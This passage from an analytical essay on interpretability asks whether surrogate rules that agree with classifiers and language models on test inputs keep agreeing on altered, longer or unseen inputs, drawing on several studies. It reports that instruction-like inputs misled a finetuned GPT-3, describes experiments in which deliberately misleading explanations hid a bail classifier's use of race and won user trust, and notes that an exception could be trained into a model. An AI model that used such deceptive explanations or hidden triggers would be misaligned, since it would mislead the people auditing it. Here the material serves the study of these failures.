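*Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) proposes ProtoSurE, a surrogate that compares a text with examples. It splits the text into sentences and measures how similar each one is to a set of learned prototypes, each represented by a real sentence from the training data. In the paper's illustration, a hotel review's sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a "cleanliness" prototype. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for the label "positive", so the sentence adds 0.87 to that label's score. Across four language models and four datasets, the surrogate matched the model's label 89.58% of the time on average. As with J-Miner, a neural network computes the inputs to the readable part, which here are the similarities.

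In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) approximate a model near a single input. They ask the model to classify a text and list its reasons with a weight for each. They then change the weights slightly, ask for new probabilities, and fit a linear formula to the results. The formula explained 16% to 42% of the variation in the probabilities, depending on the model and dataset. Chen and colleagues attribute the modest fit partly to texts for which the model's probability is already near 0 or 1 and hardly changes. They caution that the formula shows which stated reasons the model responds to and shouldn't be used to explain the underlying mechanism.

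### Agreement and shared correctness

In J-Miner, the six classifiers were wrong on 281 of the 3,300 test inputs. The 16-variable scorecards gave the same wrong label on 186 of these (66.2%), compared with about 90% agreement on the inputs the classifiers labeled correctly. Overall agreement is high largely because the classifiers were usually right.

Gao and colleagues then kept the same 16 variables but refitted the weights to the datasets' correct labels instead of the classifier's. This hardly changed anything:

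| | Weights fitted to the classifier | Weights fitted to correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean agreement with the classifier | 88.8% | 88.7% |
| Classifier's mistakes reproduced | 186 of 281 | 179 of 281 |

Over all 3,300 inputs, the scorecard with weights fitted to the classifier's answers matches the classifier on only four more inputs than the scorecard with weights fitted to the correct answers, so the two approximate the classifier about equally well. A rule and a model can agree often because both are usually correct, so high agreement alone doesn't show that the rule has captured something particular to the model.

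A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. If a model is right on a share p of inputs and a rule on a share q, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

On J-Miner's test inputs, the classifiers are right 91.5% of the time and the scorecards 85.2%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 79% of inputs. They actually agree on 88%, counting all inputs equally. The nine-point difference is because the scorecards and classifiers tend to be wrong on the same inputs.

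The scorecards reproduced 66% of the classifier's mistakes, compared with the roughly 15% expected if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's. But this doesn't necessarily mean that they use the same rule as the classifier. Some texts are ambiguous, and some of the datasets' labels are probably wrong, so any sensible classifier would miss them. The scorecards also take their variables from inside the classifier. If the network represents a sarcastic headline as sincere, the readouts will probably reflect that error, and a scorecard will repeat it whichever labels were used to fit its weights. This would explain why the refitted scorecards reproduced nearly as many mistakes as the originals. Scorecards based on literal words, which don't use the classifier's readouts, reproduced only 50.9%.

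The similarity is less surprising because, for these six tasks, the texts used to fit the scorecards included those on which Gao and colleagues had trained the classifier. A finetuned model usually gets nearly all of its training texts right, so the classifier's labels and the correct labels were probably almost the same on those texts, leaving little reason for the two fits to differ. Gao and colleagues also used the classifier's labels to choose the 16 variables for both versions. A stronger test would use texts that the classifier had never seen, both to choose the variables and to fit the weights, and would include enough of the classifier's mistakes for a rule to learn from.

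The same question applies to ProtoSurE's 89.58%, since a surrogate that learned to recognize good hotel reviews would agree with any language model that can also recognize them. The question matters less to someone who only wants to predict labels on ordinary texts, because a rule that predicts the correct label is nearly as useful there as one that predicts the model's label. For someone auditing the model, the most important inputs are those it gets wrong, and on these J-Miner's scorecards mispredict a third of the model's decisions.

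## Whether agreement carries over to other kinds of input

Gao and colleagues tested J-Miner's scorecards on new texts, but these came from the same six datasets as the texts used to derive the rules. A classifier in everyday use also receives longer texts, odd spellings and inputs written to trick it. On the behavioral view, a rule explains a model only if the two keep agreeing on inputs like these.

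### Training GPT-3 until the rules fit

Sherburn and colleagues compared five models with prompts alone, and they also finetuned GPT-3 to follow known rules because prompting hadn't been enough. With 32 unaltered examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored above 90% on only 5 of the 29 rule functions. The researchers reworded the prompt, varied the number of examples from 2 to 128, put up to five solved tasks before the problem and added written-out reasoning. None of these changes helped significantly.

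The first round of finetuning used 300 problems with unaltered inputs. The resulting model, GPT-3-plus, scored above 90% on 20 of the 29 rule functions. The researchers continued with ten functions on which, according to the paper, GPT-3-plus scored 100%. The published table doesn't quite match this description. Eleven functions score 100% in the table, but only nine of them are among the ten, and the tenth, "contains the word W at least k times", scores 93.3%.

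The second round, which produced GPT-3-c, used 500 problems in which the final input was altered, such as by changing case or inserting a space. On the ten rule functions, GPT-3-c averages 99.0% on unaltered inputs and 97.2% on altered ones, with no score below 92%.

Unlike the examples in the in-context test, all 32 examples in a finetuning prompt are unaltered, so neither the prompt nor the first round of training indicated whether "RECEIVE" counts as "receive". The second round trained GPT-3-plus to count only exact matches.

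But after that round, GPT-3-c had trained on altered inputs from the same collection as its test, so its 97.2% is closer to an in-distribution score, although the paper labels it out-of-distribution. The score shows that GPT-3-c learned to handle these alterations, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

### Leaving one alteration out

To estimate that, Sherburn and colleagues went back to GPT-3-plus, repeated the second round without one of the alterations, and then tested the model on that alteration. They did this for each of the three alterations that most often caused GPT-3 to give the wrong label: replacing the input with an instruction (92.9% of the time), markdown styling (67.6%) and inserted spaces (66.7%).

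The table gives the model's percentage agreement with each rule function on the left-out alteration. "Before" means GPT-3-plus, and "after" means the same model after training on the other alterations.

| Rule function | Markdown: before | after | Spaces: before | after | Instruction: before | after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts with W | 45.0 | 100 | 50.0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
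| Ends with W | 37.5 | 100 | 75.0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Contains W | 45.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Contains W and a digit | 35.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 95.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Contains W before W' | 27.8 | 66.7 | 31.6 | 94.7 | 0 | 100 |
| Contains W and W' | 25.0 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 90.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Contains W at least k times | 64.3 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 0 | 100 |
| Repeats W and contains W' | 31.6 | 63.2 | 26.3 | 57.9 | 0 | 100 |
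| Does not contain W | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Does not start with W | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 47.8 | 76.0 | 58.9 | 79.2 | 20.0 | 100 |

The paper reports agreement above 90% on 3 of the 10 rule functions for markdown, 6 of 10 for inserted spaces and 10 of 10 for instructions. The six include one at exactly 90.0%. (The list of ten has "W and W' in sorted order" where this table has "W before W'". Treating them as the same function reproduces the paper's counts.)

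Only "starts with W" and "ends with W" exceed 90% on all three left-out alterations, whereas GPT-3-c exceeded 90% on altered inputs for all ten functions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-3-c's test included easier alterations as well as these three. Some of the percentages also come from very few problems. Judging by the printed standard errors, "ends with W" had eight problems each for markdown and spaces, and "does not start with W" had three each.

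The experiments show that whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on what the model was trained on. A word in markdown styling is in-distribution for GPT-3-c but out-of-distribution for a model trained on everything except markdown. An out-of-distribution score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports which kinds of change the model was trained on. The in-context scores, including GPT-4's 93%, come from a stricter test in this respect, because the examples in those prompts never include the alteration under test.

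### High scores from a change of answer

GPT-3-plus, the finetuned model mentioned earlier, seemed to answer True to nearly all the instruction inputs. Its agreement with "does not contain W" was 100%, the same as on unaltered inputs, but its agreement with "contains W" was 0%. The first score alone would misleadingly suggest perfect transfer.

Scores on a rule and its negation can therefore be used to check whether a model's answers depend on the rule behind the examples. If the model gives each input the same answer under both rules, its two scores must average 50%. On instruction inputs, the average for "contains W" and "does not contain W" was exactly 50% before training on the other alterations and 100% afterwards. A model that gave the same answers under both rules could not average 100%, so the improvement is real.

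For inserted spaces, the check gives a less favorable result. Agreement with "contains W" rose from 55% to 100%, but agreement with "does not contain W" fell from 100% to 50%, so the average went from 77.5% to 75%. A space inside the target word makes the correct label False under "contains W" and True under "does not contain W", so a model that had only become more likely to answer False on inputs with broken words would agree more with the first rule and less with the second. The count of 6 out of 10 therefore probably overstates how well the model learned to handle inserted spaces. For markdown, the average rose from 72.5% to 85%, which suggests more genuine learning even though fewer rules passed 90%.

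Instructions misled GPT-3 more than any other alteration, but training on the other alterations fixed the problem completely. Three left-out alterations are too few to tell what makes one carry over better than another.

### Models that differ only on new inputs

Two models can also give the same labels on familiar inputs and different ones elsewhere. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen finetuned BERT many times to classify whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random choices in training. The copies scored almost alike on ordinary test sentences but very differently on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. For example, a model that relies on shared words will label "the guard thanked the cook" as following from "the cook thanked the guard".

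Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a preprint, set up a cleaner version of this problem. They trained 270 small Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to label strings of brackets True or False. Two rules fit all of the training strings:

- Equal count: the string has as many opening as closing brackets.
- Nesting: the brackets also pair up properly, so that at no point have more closed than opened.

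Half of the training strings, such as "(())()", satisfy both rules, and the other half, such as "((()", satisfy neither. The 1,000 out-of-distribution strings have equal counts but bad nesting, as in "())(", so the equal-count rule labels them all True and the nesting rule labels them all False.

Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution strings, so each rule agreed with each model on at least 99% of them. The two rules always disagree on the new strings, so a model that agrees with the nesting rule on a share a of them agrees with the equal-count rule on the remaining 1 − a. At least one rule therefore agrees with the model on no more than half of the new strings, despite near-perfect agreement on the in-distribution ones.

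The 270 models varied widely on the new strings. Sixty-six followed equal count on all of them, and 61 of those had only one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, agreed with nesting at least 90% of the time. A further 18 followed neither rule and answered True whenever the first bracket was an opening one. Their agreement with equal count was at least 99% on familiar strings and about 45% on new ones. They can't have used the first-bracket test on familiar strings, because it gets half of the False ones wrong.

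Li and colleagues see this as evidence that models follow one rule or another rather than something in between. That fits the one-layer models well, but these three groups contain only 112 of the 270 models, and the three-layer models in particular are spread over the whole range. Chance also matters a great deal, since in some cases changing only the initial weights or the order of the training data moved a model's agreement with nesting by more than 90 points.

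### Predicting the rule from inside the network

Labels on in-distribution strings couldn't show which rule a model would follow, so Li and colleagues looked for signs in the model's internal activity on the same strings. They examined attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that set how much each earlier token contributes to the computation at the current one. At the end of a string, where the model computes its label, some heads clearly distinguish between positions where more brackets have closed than opened and all other positions. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the in-distribution strings that contain both kinds of position.

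They then used the presence of a hierarchical head to predict whether a model would agree with nesting on more than half of the new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head did. The test missed about a third of the models that mostly agreed with nesting, because they had no such head.

A tougher test is whether the head adds anything to what researchers already know from a model's training settings, such as its number of layers. Each was scored by the probability that it ranks a random model from the nesting group above a random model from outside it, where 50% is chance. On held-out models, the head scored 85% and the training settings alone scored 95%. But when the held-out models had a combination of settings that was missing from the rest, the settings dropped to 54% while the head still scored 73%. So the head is most useful for a type of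 model that researchers haven't seen before, though even there it is far from certain.

The researchers also tested whether the heads caused the behavior, by forcing every head to give equal weight to all earlier tokens. Agreement with nesting fell in models with heads that focused on the violations in the new strings, but rose in models with heads that focused on the other positions, even though both kinds of head had predicted nesting equally well. An internal pattern can therefore predict that a model follows a rule even if the pattern reduces the model's agreement with that rule.

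The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average, so anyone testing only those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Defenders of the mechanistic view hope that knowledge of a model's internals will help where past agreement is weak evidence. These results partly support that hope, but they also show that the result of a test inside the network can depend on the inputs just as much as an agreement figure does.

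A second experiment used 79 larger models that turn statements into questions. For "the dog will chase the cat that can climb", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main auxiliary. For "the dog that can bark will sit", only moving "will", the main auxiliary, gives a proper question. All 79 models were perfect on sentences like the first, but their results differed on sentences like the second. Having an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary again predicted that a model would follow the correct rule, and 76% of the models with such a head did so. This prediction had more false alarms than in the first experiment but fewer misses. Disabling the head made almost no difference.

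Researchers using this method need many models whose behavior on new inputs they already know, so that they can learn which signs to trust. Someone predicting how one commercial classifier will behave doesn't have hundreds of independently trained copies of it.

### Approximations built from the model itself

A surrogate can fail on new inputs even if the model behaves consistently. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) compares small Transformers with simplified versions of themselves. The main models predicted the next closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

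An attention head sets its weights by comparing vectors that the network computes for each token. The researchers collected these vectors for 1,000 training strings and found the few directions along which the vectors varied most. They discarded the other directions, ran the model with the reduced vectors, and counted how often its prediction stayed the same.

With only four directions left, the simplified model matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of strings whose structure had appeared in training. On strings with new structures, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it. Using the simplified model to forecast the original's behavior would therefore have meant predicting errors that the original didn't make.

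Another simplification put all of a head's attention on its highest-scoring token. This version matched the original model on both familiar and new structures, and diverged only when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those deeper inputs, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. So an approximation can match the original on one kind of out-of-distribution input but not another, and where they differ, the approximation can be more or less accurate than the original.

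Friedman and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified models matched the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was larger for predictions that need an exact operation, such as copying a variable name from earlier in the function, than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting produced no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

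The experiments suggest that some features vary little across familiar inputs and matter only for unusual ones. A method that keeps only what explains most of the variation will drop these features, and tests on familiar inputs won't reveal the loss. Fitting the approximation to a wider range of inputs might help, but it wouldn't recover features that vary little across all of them. The experiments used small models and simplified one part at a time, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a whole classifier.

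In ArticulateRules, the rule defines the correct label, so a fall in agreement always means that the model got the label wrong. When the rule is a surrogate fitted to the model, either may have failed. Unrelated text made Granite Guardian less accurate but had little effect on GloVE's rules. In the bracket experiment, the original model's accuracy held steady while the approximation made errors. Comparing both with the correct labels shows which one failed.

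### Longer inputs and harder rules

Inputs can also change in size. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a grammar and asked whether a string follows it. For example, the grammar S → A B, A → "red", B → "door" generates "red door" but not "door red". The 200 grammars have up to 500 lines that combine symbols, like the first line in the example, and the strings have up to 50 symbols. Because the grammar is in the prompt, a model that gives wrong labels can't have inferred a different rule from ambiguous examples.

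Most of the eight models did well with small grammars and short strings. As the number of combining lines approached 500, all eight fell to chance or below. Accuracy also dropped sharply once strings were longer than roughly 5 to 15 symbols, depending on the model. Over the whole test, with True and False strings weighted equally, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 70.4%, GPT-4.1 scored 53.9%, and three small open models scored just under 50%. On the longest strings, the two smaller GPT-4.1 models answered "yes" to nearly everything, while the full GPT-4.1 mostly answered "no" at every length.

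The written reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models suggests why. On short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the grammar step by step. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed from surface features such as length. GPT-5 sorted the responses into these two types, and people checked a sample. A rule that describes such a model on short strings can fail on long ones because the model no longer uses the same method.

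The evidence for o3 and o4-mini is indirect because OpenAI doesn't show their full reasoning. Both models wrote more as strings got longer, up to a point, and then wrote less, even though the standard algorithms need more steps for longer strings. Petty and colleagues conclude that these models must also have started guessing. That seems likely given their scores, but the theoretical requirement applies to the hardest cases, and a model can sometimes reject a string correctly after a quick check.

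Petty and colleagues published the final version in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, but they tested OpenAI's models in April and May 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A newer model might reach the same point with larger grammars, or it might have no such point in this range.

In the preprint *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), models had to infer the rule from up to 100 labelled examples, as in ArticulateRules. The nine tasks included checking whether a string contains "abcabb" and whether it has an even number of zeros. With many examples in the prompt, their order and the proportion of each label made little difference. But accuracy fell as the test inputs moved away from the distribution of the examples.

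The fall was greatest for step-by-step reasoning and for instructions rewritten by an algorithm, though both methods otherwise worked well on some tasks. Choosing a prompt by its in-distribution score, as Sherburn and colleagues did, may therefore not select the one whose agreement carries over to other kinds of input. The four models de Wynter tested, including GPT-4o, are also old by now.

### What agreement on altered inputs supports

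High agreement on altered inputs supports a claim only about the alterations tested, and only if agreement is reported separately for each one. If each of the 15 alterations in ArticulateRules has the same number of problems, a model that was always right on 14 of them and always wrong on the last would score 93.3%. GPT-4's top-3 score is 93.12%, so although it probably didn't fail in such an extreme way, the average can't rule that out.

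Extending the claim to new kinds of change requires counting each kind as one observation, however many inputs it has. Suppose the tested kinds were a random sample of all the kinds that users will produce, and the rule held up on all m of them. Then, with 95% confidence, the rule holds up on at least a share 0.05^(1/m) of all kinds, the same formula as for single inputs. This lower bound is 37% for m = 3 and 82% for m = 15, and raising it to 95% would take 59 kinds. Testing more inputs of the same kinds would make each score more precise but would not raise these bounds.

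Real tests don't sample kinds of input at random, since nobody has a list to draw from. Researchers choose alterations they can think of and a program can apply, which probably makes the bounds too generous. For their left-out tests, Sherburn and colleagues chose the three alterations that were hardest for GPT-3, which has the opposite effect.

Scores on left-out kinds of alteration are still the best available evidence about untested kinds, because in both cases the model hasn't trained on the change. For a fitted surrogate, the left-out kind must also be absent from the data used to choose and fit the rule. The test can be repeated with each kind left out in turn, and the lowest scores matter more than the mean. For "contains W", the three left-out scores were 70%, 100% and 100%. These are a better guide to a fourth kind than GPT-3-c's 100% on alterations it was trained on.

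## Whether agreement can single out one rule

If a rule matches a model on every test, including tests with held-out alterations, then any other rule that gives the test inputs the same labels also matches, whatever labels it gives to other inputs. There are 10^15 possible five-word inputs, so even a long test leaves nearly all of them unchecked.

Someone who wants to know whether a model responds to the word "lizard" or to any animal, or whether a bail classifier uses a defendant's race, needs a way to rule out competing rules.

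### Rival rules that fit the same labels

Sherburn and colleagues mention an odd rule, "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'". It gives the same label as "contains the word 'lizard'" on every input without "zyrpluk". Inputs built from a list of common words never contain this made-up word, so testing more of them will not distinguish the two rules.

Suppose the exception is an ordinary word on the list, such as "butter". A random five-word input contains it with probability 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. The chance that none of 32 random inputs contains it is 0.999^160, or about 85%. A researcher would need 599 random inputs for a 95% chance of including "butter". If half of the inputs contain "lizard", as they might in a test with balanced labels, the exception makes no difference on that half, and the chance that none of the 32 inputs reveals it rises to about 92%.

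Any of the other 999 words could be the exception, and each gives a rival rule. Thirty-two inputs contain at most 160 different words, so at least 839 of these rules are consistent with a score of 32 out of 32.

Another rule that fits equally well can also be on the researchers' own list. In ArticulateRules, "contains 'lizard' at least 3 times" and "contains 'lizard' between 3 and 5 times" are instances of different rule functions, but they give the same label to every five-word input.

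The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the general problem in the mid-twentieth century with an invented word, "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which make conflicting predictions about emeralds not examined by that date. Both inferences have the same logical form, so Goodman concluded that a good inference also needs the right categories, which the observations alone don't supply.

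### How many random tests a list of rules needs

If a researcher starts with a fixed list of candidate rules, random tests can eliminate most of the bad ones. Take a rule that disagrees with the model on more than a share ε of inputs. The chance that it matches on m independent random inputs is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the list H contains |H| rules, the chance that any such rule survives all m tests is less than |H| × e^(−εm), because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. This is no more than δ when

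m ≥ (1/ε) × ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ).

With that many tests, the researcher rejects every rule on the list whose disagreement exceeds ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The number of tests required grows slowly with the length of the list of rules. A template with two blanks, such as "contains W before W'", yields 999,000 rules from 1,000 words, so two such templates give about two million. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives 20 × (14.5 + 3.0), or about 350 tests, and doubling the list adds only 14 more. A single rule chosen in advance needs 59 matches in a row for the same level of confidence.

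But the guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the list of rules before seeing the labels, and a long enough list makes the formula useless. If the exceptions to "contains 'lizard'" can be any set of the other 999 words, there are 2^999 rules, and the formula requires about 13,900 tests. If every possible way of labelling the 10^15 inputs counts as a rule, the formula requires more tests than there are inputs.

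The surviving rules may still disagree with the model on up to 5% of inputs, and with one another. After 350 random five-word inputs, about 170 of the 999 possible exception words would typically not have appeared. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it does not cover "zyrpluk".

### Choosing inputs that separate the rules

A researcher who can choose the inputs does much better. They can find an input on which the remaining rules disagree, get the model's label for it, and discard the rules that gave the other label.

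If a model has labelled many lower-case inputs, and "lizard" was the only animal mentioned in them, three rules fit its labels: the exact word "lizard", that word in any capitalization, and any animal's name in any capitalization.

| Input | Exact "lizard" | "Lizard" in any case | Any animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lizard stone river paper green | True | True | True |
| winter glass doctor lemon street | False | False | False |
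| LIZARD stone river paper green | False | True | True |
| gecko stone river paper green | False | False | True |

The third input separates the exact rule from the other two, which more inputs like the first two will never do. If the model answers False, only the exact rule still matches its answers. If it answers True, its answer to the fourth input distinguishes between the other two rules. All of these queries must use the same prompt, whereas each problem in ArticulateRules has its own.

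The surviving rule is only the best one on the list of candidates. If the model answers True to both "LIZARD" and "gecko", the animal rule fits, but "names a reptile" would fit too if it were on the list. An input with "horse" would distinguish the two rules.

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of surviving rules. Two million rules could therefore shrink to one in 21 queries if some input always split the survivors evenly. With one-word exceptions, no input does this, because a five-word input can test only five of them. Covering all 999 words takes 200 chosen inputs without "lizard", or about 2,000 random ones for a 95% chance of covering them all. An exception that requires two words together is much harder to find. There are 498,501 pairs and each input contains ten, so testing them all would take nearly 50,000 inputs.

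### A search for counterexamples in recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) automated this kind of search in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They studied recurrent networks, an older type of neural network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a vector after each one. The rules they extracted were finite automata, which also read one symbol at a time but move among a fixed number of states. An automaton accepts or rejects a string depending on the state it finishes in.

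They used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from a teacher who can label any given string and say whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton labels incorrectly. A network can easily label strings but not check a proposed automaton, so Weiss and her colleagues approximated the check.

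1. L\* proposes an automaton that fits all the labels so far.
2. The program builds a second, rougher automaton by grouping the network's internal vectors, and looks for conflicts between the two.
3. The network labels the strings involved in a conflict. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L\* gets a counterexample and revises its proposal. If the rough automaton is wrong, the program splits one of its groups and searches again.

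Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has labelled the string. But the two automata can match each other and still differ from the network. The search recovered exactly the intended rule in 36 of 54 runs on networks trained on random automata. In one run it stopped too early, at a two-state automaton that fitted the network poorly.

One of the networks with perfect scores was trained to recognize simple email addresses, and its accuracy was 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no counterexample beyond one that the researchers had supplied at the start.

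The test score was correct. By the formula for a single rule, 2,000 matches support the claim that the network and the intended rule agree on more than 99.8% of strings drawn in the same way. But the network was following a different rule that gave the same labels on those strings.

Another network was trained to check whether brackets were balanced in strings that also contained letters. It classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Each counterexample from the search let L\* handle one more level of nesting, up to eight levels, while random sampling got it to only two. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted as balanced.

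Showing that a rule is wrong is easier than finding the right one. For the email network, L\* eventually produced an automaton with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

The method would be hard to apply to a large language model because L\* tries every symbol after every state. That is manageable with the 28 or 38 symbols in these experiments, but not with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. But the lesson about test scores doesn't depend on the type of network.

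### Which of two fitting features a model prefers

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured which rule a language model tends to follow when two rules fit all the examples in a prompt. In one of their prompts, every example labelled 1 was a favorable film review and every example labelled 0 was an unfavorable restaurant review. The labels could depend on sentiment or on topic, and the model's label for a favorable restaurant review shows which rule it followed.

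The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3, davinci and text-davinci-002. OpenAI had further trained the second to follow instructions. Each prompt had 16 examples, and the two features gave opposite labels on all 1,200 test inputs, so a model's rates of agreement with the two features add up to 100%.

Both models generally classified film and restaurant reviews by sentiment rather than by topic, length, punctuation, capital letters or the presence of a word such as "food". Neither clearly favored one feature over another when detecting toxic comments.

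The models differed on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the usual task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The table gives each model's percentage agreement with the rival feature. For the last column, the researchers replaced half of the examples with ones that fitted only the rival feature.

| Rival feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002, rival favored |
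| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government text or fiction | 87.9 | 28.7 | 66.0 |
| Government text or phone call | 89.1 | 39.5 | 85.4 |
| Length of second sentence | 52.3 | 27.3 | 40.1 |
| Negation in second sentence | 41.9 | 34.7 | 35.4 |
| Shared words | 69.5 | 39.2 | 51.9 |

Davinci's labels matched the type of text much more often than the intended task, while text-davinci-002's labels matched the intended task more often in every comparison. Many of the figures are close to 50%, so in those cases neither feature describes the model's labels well.

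In the last column, the rival feature fitted all 16 examples and the intended one fitted only half, but text-davinci-002 still agreed with the intended feature on about 60% of inputs for length and about 65% for negation. So the rule that best approximates a prompted model may contradict some of the examples in its prompt. Changing the label words from 0 and 1 to words that describe the rival feature sometimes worked better than adding these examples. It raised agreement with the first feature in the table from 28.7% to 95.5%, but had little effect on length, negation or shared words.

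Si and colleagues ran these tests in January 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated them directly on current models. A newer preprint, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), compares ambiguous examples with examples that identify the task, using two Qwen models and two to eight examples per prompt. Accuracy was consistently higher with examples that identified the task, and the advantage generally grew with the number of examples. The comparison shows that ambiguity still matters for more recent models, but doesn't measure which features they prefer.

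### High agreement without the feature that matters

If two features are correlated in the data, a rule that uses one can reproduce the decisions of a classifier that uses the other. Rudin made this argument about COMPAS, whose workings are secret. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested it on a bail classifier they had built, so they knew which features it used.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which features a bail decision should and shouldn't depend on. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the other two. They fitted three sets of if-then rules to its labels. To see whether participants would trust the classifier enough to deploy it, they showed each one either the classifier's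 own rules or one of the three approximations.

| What participants saw | Agreement with classifier | Would trust it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and both court-record features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the court-record features | 98.2% | 88% |

The three approximations differ by at most 1.6 points in agreement, so agreement gives almost no help in choosing between them. One names the features that the classifier ignores and omits those it uses. Participants who saw that version trusted the classifier, even though they had been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Only 41 people took part in this stage, about ten per group, but the differences between groups are large enough that they are probably not due to chance.

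Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that perfect agreement can mislead in the same way. Their proof uses two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the data. The classifier returns True when x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation returns True when x₁ is, so the two match on every input that can occur. They would differ only on an input where one feature is negative and the other isn't, which someone would have to construct.

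In the bail case, a researcher could change only each defendant's recorded race and check whether any of the classifier's labels change. The third approximation implies that none will. In a related test, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other participants request explanations broken down by features of their choice, including race. Only one of the six trusted the classifier.

These experiments used tables of personal data instead of text. Text contains even more substitutes for a forbidden feature, since names, places and dialect can correlate with race.

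### Whether simplicity settles the matter

A natural reply is to prefer the shortest rule that fits. "Contains 'lizard'" is shorter than "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and nothing in the data supports the extra word.

There is a sound mathematical version of this idea. Instead of treating all candidates equally, the researcher gives each rule h a weight p(h) before testing, with larger weights for shorter rules and a total of at most 1. The earlier argument still works if each rule gets its own share, δ × p(h), of the allowance for error. The number of tests needed for a given rule is then

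m ≥ (1/ε) × ( ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ) ).

With ε and δ at 0.05 as before, a rule with a weight of one in a thousand needs about 200 matching tests, and a rule with a weight of one in a billion needs about 475. A perfect score is better evidence for a short rule than for a long one because there are fewer short rules, so one of them is less likely to fit by luck.

But this supports only the claim that the short rule will keep agreeing with the model on similar inputs. A longer rule may agree just as well, and the formula gives no reason to think the model follows the shorter one. The formula also holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favor rules like "grue".

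A rule's length also depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Goodman defined a companion word, "bleen", which swaps the two colors in the definition of "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", and would find "all emeralds are grue" the simpler claim. Similarly, in a programming language that ignores case by default, the case-insensitive rule for "lizard" is shorter because the exact rule needs an extra condition.

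The reply therefore depends on the claim that training makes models favor rules that people find simple. Researchers describe neural networks as having a "simplicity bias". But *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), a preprint, treats this as a general concept and notes that the field lacks precise ways to describe such tendencies. Another preprint, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), argues that the tendencies of large networks resemble soft preferences more than hard limits on what they can learn. A soft preference makes an odd rule unlikely but still possible.

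The results from Si and colleagues suggest that length alone doesn't determine which rule a model follows. "Contains the word 'food'" is a much shorter program than any test for whether a review is favorable, but both versions of GPT-3 generally classified by sentiment. Sentiment may be simple for a network trained on millions of reviews. If so, a rule's length in English or in code is a poor guide to how simple it is for the model.

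Sherburn and colleagues call the "zyrpluk" rule unlikely because of what models learn in training, not because of its length. The argument is convincing for that rule, since nothing in ordinary training would lead a model to connect a made-up word with lizards. It would fail if someone had deliberately trained the exception into the model. Their prompt also hints that the pattern is simple, which should favor short rules in their experiments but not in a classifier without that hint.

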